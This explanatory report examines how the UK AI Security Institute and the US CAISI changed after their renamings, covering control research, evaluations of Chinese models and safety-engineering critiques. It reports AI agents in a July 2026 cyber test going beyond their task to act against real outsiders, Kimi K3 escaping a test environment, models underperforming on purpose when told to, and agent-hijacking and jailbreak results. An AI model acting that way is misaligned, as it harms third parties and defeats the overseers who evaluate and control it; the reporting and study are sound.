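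The control team assumes that a model might work against its operators and asks whether monitoring and restricted permissions would stop it. The team writes "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. One sketches how a company might show that an AI agent working inside it would not leak sensitive data. The argument depends on three claims: that testers found the full extent of the agent's ability to steal data, that the controls work as well in daily use as they did in the tests, and that the developer made cautious predictions from the results. The argument fails if the testers underestimated the agent.

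Alignment research instead aims to produce models that do not attempt harm in the first place. The institute began with honesty because a deceptive model could hide its other flaws. Its researchers look for mathematical proofs that a model will be honest if its training has, in a certain sense, run to completion. Real training may stop short of that point, so the team also needs experiments to test whether the proofs apply to actual models.

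The institute cut its work on bias but otherwise expanded its work on society, the area one would expect a security institute to reduce. The agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. Its subjects include people's overreliance on AI, risks to health from unreliable answers, changes in the labour market, and markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact. These cases usually involve no attacker. The human influence team studies manipulation, which can be deliberate, but also the one-sided emotional bonds some users form with chatbots.

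That team's best-known work is a study of political persuasion published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in experiments with 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far the models shifted their political opinions. Models that the researchers had trained to persuade, or told to fill their answers with facts and evidence, shifted opinions most, but they also tended to get more facts wrong. Although the AI Security Institute was supposed to have nothing to do with free speech, it was still featuring this study of how people form political views on its homepage in the autumn of 2026, next to research on cyber attacks.

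The institute's other publications show a similar mixture. In May 2024, before the renaming, it presented Inspect, a free software tool for evaluating models, and the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, for which it had provided the secretariat. In Munich, Kyle cited the report's 2025 edition for its warning that models themselves could become a source of danger. The institute's first public summary of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), draws on two years of tests from before and after the change of name and has a section on loss of control. According to the technology trade association techUK in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers found that models had some of the abilities needed for self-replication but would probably fail outside the laboratory. Some models could also deliberately underperform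 in a test when told to. In May and June 2026 the institute published work on cyber attacks, on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and on how chatbots respond when users ask what they are.

Ministers have used some of this work more than the rest. In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and found it much better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tried before. The government included the finding in its *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* (2026) within about a week of Anthropic's announcement. Companies can act on a cyber result, for example by repairing their software faster, but a paper about honesty proofs is harder to turn into advice for businesses. The institute's public image may therefore have moved further towards security than its research did.

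### Money, staff and secrecy

Spending figures might show how much the balance has changed, but the government has not published any that allow a clear comparison. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million from the latest Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Besides the testing of advanced models, the £500 million must cover AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the office did not say how much the institute would get.

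The grants are a little more informative. In 2024 the institute offered outside researchers up to £8.5 million for work on "systemic" safety, such as how hospitals or banks might cope with AI failures. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. This was its largest new grant programme under the security name, and it funds research on a problem that has no human adversary.

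The institute's appointments are weak evidence that its work did change. By June 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, who according to the AI Security Institute had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. A former intelligence official brings useful knowledge of cyber attacks, and perhaps a habit of confidentiality. But the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from AI governance, and Beaumont was no longer in charge by November, when Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as directors.

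The research agenda says that the "full scope" of the institute's methods and aims could not be published, and it leaves out the work on dual-use science entirely. Not all of this secrecy can be attributed to the new name, because a description of exactly where models help with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and officials had expected to handle such knowledge since 2023. The institute has also published a comparison of cyber abilities that covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, although Kyle had said it could not discuss its results on foreign models in public. The two models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

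The institute's public record shows no clear case of it withholding a kind of result it used to release, which would have been a sign of securitization. But outsiders cannot judge how much more it now shares with the defence and intelligence services than with everyone else, which is where the closer partnerships matter most.

### An accident in a security test

In July 2026 the institute had its own accident during a routine test of how well AI agents could carry out cyber attacks in a simulated network. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, nearly all by one model. The most serious attempts failed, in one case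 because a person outside the institute noticed something wrong, and investigators found no evidence of resulting harm.

Nobody at the institute wanted this or had told the agents to deceive anyone. Judged by intent, it was a safety failure, even though it happened during a study of deliberate attacks at a body named for security. The causes resembled those of an industrial accident. In some runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so it looked impossible to the agent within the rules. No one had forbidden the agents to act against outsiders. Monitoring was general and caught the activity only afterwards. The institute also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

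The remedies came mostly from security practice. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and new checks on how staff design them. The National Cyber Security Centre helped. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the accident, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work. In this case, closer ties with a security agency made the institute's work safer.

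When the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". Because of the accident, that was no longer true eight months later. The institute warned against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and it could not establish how far the agent had understood that its actions were real.

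The institute's security team found the problem on 28 July, and the institute published an account on 4 August, with a longer technical report. It told the people and organisations affected, and said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. No equivalent of the nuclear notification convention, adopted after Chernobyl, required it to do so. If the institute had become secretive when it changed its name, it would probably have kept quiet, particularly about an accident that embarrassed it. But one voluntary disclosure does not amount to a reporting system, and this one concerned the institute's own mistake rather than a company's.

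### The directors' letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Burnham had the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published the next day and read parts of it to a committee of senior MPs. The Labour MP Liam Byrne printed the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

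The directors told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which specialists call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with much uncertainty, that on the present course AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes them as saying that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

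The institute set out the reasoning in more detail in its *Technical primer* (2026), published alongside the letter. AI agents already write code and run experiments for the companies that make them. If a better model does more of this research, and the research produces a better model, each generation could take less time to develop than the last. Evaluators would then have less time to measure a new model's abilities and test safeguards for it. Models would also be able to help with serious cyber attacks or biological weapons sooner, so a problem of control can make misuse worse too. But the feedback is not certain to accelerate, and the *Technical primer* also gives reasons why progress might slow.

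The best evidence for the government's claim of continuity is that, twenty-one months after the renaming, the heads of the AI Security Institute chose to warn the prime minister about a danger that can arise without an attacker. Ministers had asked the institute to study that danger, among others, in 2023.

The older term "AI safety" had come back too. Burnham's office promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Burnham also said he would offer the institute's expertise to other countries. Yet he presented the warning together with news of a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a promise to strengthen the country's cyber defences. Investigations were still going on, but he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers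 had used AI tools. He did not separate accidents from attacks, and a prime minister deciding what to do about AI may have little reason to.

### Whether the institute should have legal powers

The institute had no authority to regulate developers before it was renamed, and it still has none. In 2023 it was "not a regulator", and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It hoped instead to work out good practice with them, which might later become formal standards. This continuity is less reassuring, because the 2023 arrangement relied on companies' goodwill when models were much weaker, and the institute itself now says that several practices for managing risk have fallen behind.

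In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from government. At the end of November 2026 the institute was still a directorate of his old department, and Burnham was still asking companies to be open about what they knew. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

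The case for compulsion is that a voluntary tester sees only what companies choose to show. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A newer reason is that if companies use unreleased models to build the next ones, some of the danger arises before there is a product to test. An agreement about testing before release may then come too late, and an evaluator would need to know what is happening inside the company during development. Byrne pressed Burnham on this, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it was using AI in its own work, and asking whether the companies would really accept the government's principles.

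Burnham answered that people in the companies were themselves worried and had told him governments needed to intervene. One of his four principles was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. He did not say whether those experts would have a legal right to be there.

One objection to giving the institute legal powers is that it has obtained unusually deep access by being useful and discreet. Companies let it switch off their filters, and they might be slow to do that for an official who could fine them. A firm that expects enforcement may send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers and hand over the minimum. British law also has limited reach over American companies, which could delay a release in Britain or do their most sensitive work elsewhere. These objections are weaker against a power to demand documents,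 which would be a fairly small burden on a well-run company and would help the institute learn what to ask for. A power to block a release would require a standard for what is safe enough, and the institute has never set one.

Parliament could also give the powers to a different body. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety must keep their regulators separate from the organisations that promote nuclear power, although a regulator may rely on outside laboratories for technical advice. In the same way, a new AI regulator could order a test and the institute could carry it out. The institute's researchers would keep at least part of their working relationship with developers, and a company could no longer simply refuse the test.

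For now, new legal duties are coming through cybersecurity law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, and would fine those that fail to comply. Ministers have not announced a similar deadline for AI developers to report when their models act against instructions. They have said only that they want developers to report incidents quickly and will explore whether the bill and related rules should cover systems that evade human oversight.

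## The American center: deregulation, national security or both

British ministers said their institute would go on as before, but Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, promised change. When he announced the center's new name in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet most of the tasks he gave the center were about national security. For about a year, the center tested models much as before. In 2026, the White House took closer control of it, and the public began to learn less about its results.

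### The statement of 3 June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center. One is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. For instance, a company whose AI agents read customers' emails might want a common test of whether a malicious email can take control of an agent. The center could provide one, but the company would not have to use it.

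Four of the tasks concern testing. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with those of "adversaries" and look for backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' products. It would also work on testing methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

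The remaining task is closer to trade diplomacy. The center would "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. British ministers gave their institute no such task. The task creates a conflict of interest, because if the center finds a serious fault in an American model, foreign regulators have a reason to act.

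The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Its use of the word "demonstrable" may have mattered more than the near absence of "safety". In 2025 an evaluator could measure how much a chatbot helped a novice with a chemical recipe, but loss of control was still largely a prediction. A center that waited for a demonstration would be late to address that risk. However, Lutnick offered his list of risks only as examples, so he did not exclude loss of control.

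His attack on regulation is harder to connect with the institute, which had never regulated anyone. Its agreements with companies were voluntary both before and after the renaming. But the statement did reassure companies that the government would not turn its tests into rules.

The administration's case for combining the two aims is fairly coherent. On this view, American companies lead in AI because the government leaves them alone, and their lead makes the country safer. Officials should therefore test for dangers that could help an enemy, warn buyers about Chinese products and otherwise not interfere. President Trump argued along the same lines a year later in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He refused to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation" and warned that advanced AI raised "new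 national security considerations".

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy, thought the institute had survived largely intact. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes him on the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the planned tests of American and foreign models. He said the center now needed enough money and authority.

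Paulo Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, read the same announcement as a change of priorities. In his account, the old institute stood for reducing long-term risks and for public accountability, while the new one put innovation, speed and global competition first.

Carson was judging the center's tasks and Carvao was judging its purpose, so both could be right. A chemist can ask a model the same questions in either period, but her managers might use the answers to warn the public, to help a company fix its product, or to show that American models are better than Chinese ones.

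### Security work that began under the old name

Much of the security work predated Lutnick's statement. On 20 November 2024, near the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists among its members the Defense Department and its signals intelligence arm, the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The members planned to build tests together and to examine models for risks involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and conventional military power.

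The institute announced the TRAINS taskforce in the same week that it helped launch the Network in San Francisco. It was therefore already working with intelligence officials at home, while offering open technical cooperation abroad, when it still had "safety" in its name. The taskforce continued after the renaming, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

The center's partnership with the company Scale AI has lasted through all three of the center's names. They agreed in February 2025 to develop tests together, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. DualChem, the resulting set of 600 questions, came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the questions are deliberately ambiguous, since a chemist might use the same procedure to make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested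 about 30 models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best got about 67% right. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

On the content of the testing, then, Carson was largely right. Lutnick inherited a national security programme and kept it.

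### The tests of Chinese models

The center's most visible work after the renaming was a series of reports on Chinese models, which the administration had requested in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The earliest, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared that September and compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that the center had built with universities and federal agencies. Keeping a benchmark private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

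In software engineering and cyber tasks, where the gap was widest, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. The center tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an assistant summarising an inbox might find an email with instructions to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software. The center also tried a common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American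 models.

Announcing the results, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His language supports Carvao's interpretation, as does the institute's choice of models to test. In late 2024 it had published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but its main public reports after the renaming were about Chinese models, which it compared with American ones.

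The center's measurements were less partisan than the press release and included results favorable to Chinese models. In December 2025 the center reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed leading American models in cyber and software tasks but beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%. In July 2026 it found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

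| Chinese model | Date of report | Ability compared with American models | Another finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind on almost every benchmark | Repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Behind in cyber and software tasks | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English |
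| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Strongest in mathematics, software and natural science |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to a leading model released six months earlier | Never refused to help develop a cyber attack in ten agent tasks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well behind in cyber tasks | Once completed a simulated attack on a company network |

The sources for the later reports are NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

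The center ran the Kimi K3 tests with the UK institute. The model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. They warned that a real network would be harder, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

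Nearly all of this is about attack, misuse or censorship. The UK institute publishes similar cyber tests, but it also publishes research on whether models will stay honest and under control. The American reports include no such research, although in July 2026 the center still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI.

### The halt in publication

On 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave much of the work on cyber risks to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted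 partners. The order gave NIST, the center's parent agency, only a right to be consulted.

A year earlier, Lutnick had put the center in charge of *unclassified* evaluations of national security risks. The government has reasonable grounds for classifying some of this work, as the UK institute does for not publishing its research on dual-use science. But engineers outside government cannot check a classified test for mistakes, and companies that buy AI products cannot use its results.

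A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a U.S. Senate letter (2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and did not dispute the need for some secrecy. He argued that published results help companies and researchers improve their own tests, and that the center had warned American businesses in its reports about faults in DeepSeek's models. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

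The halt was incomplete, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. But neither included a test for censorship, as the center's report had the previous December. For that report, the center asked models about politically sensitive subjects in four languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each answer matched. Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

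Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick in August why those results had stopped and what justified blocking the center's reports. He also asked about Kimi K3, which had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet that month. Such an escape is a safety failure if unintended, but Khanna raised it as a national security risk posed by Chinese AI.

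The center still publishes testing methods, which companies can adopt voluntarily, but the public now hears more about how to test a model than about what the government finds in its own tests. On 24 November the center released a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Early in the year it had issued similar draft advice on making test results valid and reproducible, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) was therefore slightly too sweeping in saying that the center had "stopped publishing its research" by November. The standards work in Lutnick's statement also continues.

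### Directors and money

The center had three leaders within four months in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, while Khanna's letter cites reporting that the White House forced Fall out. NIST director Arvind Raman then also became the center's acting head, and in November it still had no permanent director.

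Congress allotted the center up to $10 million for 2026, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer also counted a government loan, which brought the center's funding for the year to about $15 million. It estimated that the UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

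The small budget is poor evidence of deregulation after the renaming, because Congress also set aside up to $10 million in 2024, when "safety" was still in the name. But the center's responsibilities have grown, and the models it tests have become far more capable. Transformer reported that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with some of their strongest models of 2026 listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the American center. The center may have found weaknesses and reported them privately.

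### The second renaming

The center's third name came from Trump's 29 September 2026 order on vocabulary, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order covers official letters, websites and reports. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order sets no deadline for the switch and leaves existing documents unchanged.

The change at the center can be dated to within two weeks. NIST last edited its general page on the subject, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order, and the name CAISSI was in the press by 12 October. Simply swapping the terms would have produced the "Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation", but the actual name rearranges the words, which keeps the abbreviation close to the old one and puts innovation ahead of standards.

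The center's legal basis is weak because a later president can revoke the executive order, which binds federal agencies, and Congress has not put any of the center's three names into law. The order defined "Super Intelligence" using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the center's subject did not change, but it also asked the president's science adviser to propose a new definition by 28 November. Specialists generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything, whereas the center tests the models that companies sell today.

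Trump explained this renaming by saying that AI is "not artificial, it's super", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. He said nothing about security and little about safety, though he added that AI might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. Some agencies were still using "AI" in December, even though Trump had called people who did so "the enemy".

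### Closer to the White House

Control of the center began to shift before it got its third name. According to Reuters' summary of a report in The Information, Lutnick invited two White House officials in about April 2026 to help him manage it. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. When Budd wanted the center to publish again in June, he wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross and copied Lutnick.

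In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials into its own offices, where they would answer to the same two men. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

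Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because good tests are of little use if nobody with power reads the results. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry, or use tests to punish companies they dislike. The removal of Burns makes the fear of punishment more plausible, since his former employer seems to have been a factor.

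Reporting to the national cyber director brings the center closer to security officials. But Kratsios is responsible for science and technology, and the White House gave coordination as its reason, not an emergency. The move is better described as tighter central political control, which can happen to an agency in any field.

### The September accord

On the day he ordered the change of vocabulary, Trump reached a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies. The Associated Press reported that he asked them for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming accounts of AI systems escaping their makers' control. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) describes him as backing self-regulation while promising to keep America's lead over China.

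The terms have since become more specific. In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

An auditor inside a company could see what a tester of finished models cannot, such as whether managers ignored a warning from their engineers. The safety teams also cover ground that Lutnick's statement left out, and their name includes the word "safety", which he had dropped. But each company is to hire its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may have to start work without an agreed measure of what is good enough. In November the administration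 had not yet explained how it would monitor the accord. This is deregulation in a weak sense, in that officials have named a danger and asked the industry to deal with it without making anything compulsory.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The strongest evidence for securitization is a decision in which the center had only a small part. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology, on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not immediately tell which of its users were foreign, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. The government cited an undisclosed national security concern. According to lawmakers quoted by CyberScoop, officials later described it as a narrow finding about a jailbreak. The government and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days before reaching an agreement.

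The center appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Transformer reports, however, that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the center's evaluations had little influence.

For securitization to succeed, Buzan and his colleagues require a claim that survival is at stake, an audience that accepts it, and a measure that breaks the normal rules. Cutting off a product that many Americans were using, for a reason the public could not examine, was unusual. But the Commerce Department used an existing legal power, and a narrow jailbreak falls short of a threat to the nation's survival. The claim also failed to persuade lawmakers, an important audience, who accepted that the security concerns might be real but still objected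 to decisions that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". It was a securitizing move that had real consequences but did not win general consent.

The classified cyber tests and the pause in the center's reports come closer to lasting securitization. Officials now publish fewer results of this kind than they used to, and they tied the change to an order about national security. But securitization only partly describes the change. Secrecy about how a model attacks computers can protect people, but the security argument does not explain why the censorship results disappeared, because hiding whether a Chinese chatbot repeats party slogans protects nobody from an attacker.

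Central control explains more of what happened in 2026, including the dismissal of Burns and the new reporting lines. It may also describe the system for testing new models. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for covered frontier models in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but after Anthropic lost two products for more than two weeks, a company might hesitate to refuse an invitation to cooperate. If so, companies face a kind of regulation without public rules, contrary to what Lutnick had promised them.

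### A law for the center

Congress has been trying to settle the center's position through legislation. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security" but keeping the abbreviation CAISI.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, although Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The $20 million would be about a quarter of what the UK institute has.

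Carson's reading is more credible because the bill has supporters from both parties, who evidently thought the center's work was worth keeping after two years of political change. The bill also shows again that a name determines little, since it would put "security" in a body's title while making it harder for a president to redirect or close that body without public debate.

In August, senators made a broader request in another U.S. Senate letter (2026). They called for "a public, durable, and technically grounded framework" in law for evaluating the most advanced models, and for an unclassified explanation of current policy in the meantime. They argued that clear rules would strengthen national security because companies would know what to expect and the government could still act quickly against a real danger.

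The House bill would only call for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or War departments, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with finding fault with a company's product. Until Congress decides, developers have no legal duty to give the center their models or to act on its findings.

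## The view that national security work weakens safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf worries that the institutes' security work will lower safety standards, though its supporters expect it to make AI testing more useful. Khlaaf is a safety engineer who once worked at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies. She fears that armed forces will adopt AI systems that could not pass the checks engineers apply to reactors and aircraft.

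In her statement on the British renaming, Khlaaf (2025) focused on the UK institute's new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks of military AI, such as enemies extracting sensitive data from a model. But she warned that superficial checks could give military AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and she wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

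The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) described the renaming as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus, from harms in general to attacks. On that view, the institute's original focus was right. Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the problem began earlier, when AI companies and AI safety organisations adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its requirements. If they are right, restoring the name "AI Safety Institute" would not fix the problem.

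### What safety engineers require

Safety engineers assess a particular system in a particular setting. A language model that drafts letters for a general creates different hazards from the same model choosing targets, so engineers would examine the two uses separately. For each use, they list the ways the system could hurt people and trace the faults that might cause that harm. They also need to know how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of harm a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. People who didn't build the system should then check the evidence that it stays below the threshold.

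Their nuclear example comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the numerical analysis of risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the everyday risks that people accept. His design target was far stricter, at one in 100 million. In a country of 50 million people, the limit would allow 5,000 deaths a year and the target one death every two years. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote converts the target to 0.1 deaths per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01.)

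For individual systems, engineers often use safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how reliably a protective function works when needed. If an automatic cut-off must stop armed drones from firing 1,000 times a year because friendly soldiers are in the way, the expected number of failures per year is 1,000 multiplied by the chance that the cut-off fails each time.

| Level | Chance of failure each time | Expected failures a year |
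|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

If an army accepted SIL 1 instead of SIL 3, the maximum expected number of failures would rise from one a year to 100. Some of the shots fired in these failures would miss, but the risk to soldiers would still be a hundred times higher.

A looser threshold is also much quicker to meet. To be 95% confident that the cut-off fails less than 0.1% of the time, engineers need about 3,000 realistic trials with no failures. For a limit of 10%, they need only about 30. An official in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the looser limit, especially if each new version of the software needs its own trials.

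### How the vocabulary changed

Khlaaf and Myers West call the change "safety revisionism". They argue that "safety" in AI came to mean either alignment (trying to make models pursue the goals people intend) or the measurement of dangerous abilities. Neither shows how often a given system will fail at its job. For example, a model could refuse every request for a nerve agent recipe and still mistake a bus for a tank.

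They make a similar complaint about safety cases, the structured arguments that the UK institute also writes. Engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets an existing target. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind instead used one to produce a target. In other proposals, AI companies promised that models would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but did not define the term or state how unlikely such a catastrophe had to be.

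The term "red-teaming" also changed meaning. In cybersecurity, it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond. AI companies use it for attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. These attempts can reveal a fault, but they cannot show that faults are rare.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general tests of ability. Aviation authorities certify specific aircraft designs under specific rules, not vehicles in general. A model's score on a set of puzzles is likewise poor evidence of how it would handle intercepted phone calls in a war. They apply this criticism to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that assessed AI models for military use, and say the UK institute took a similar approach.

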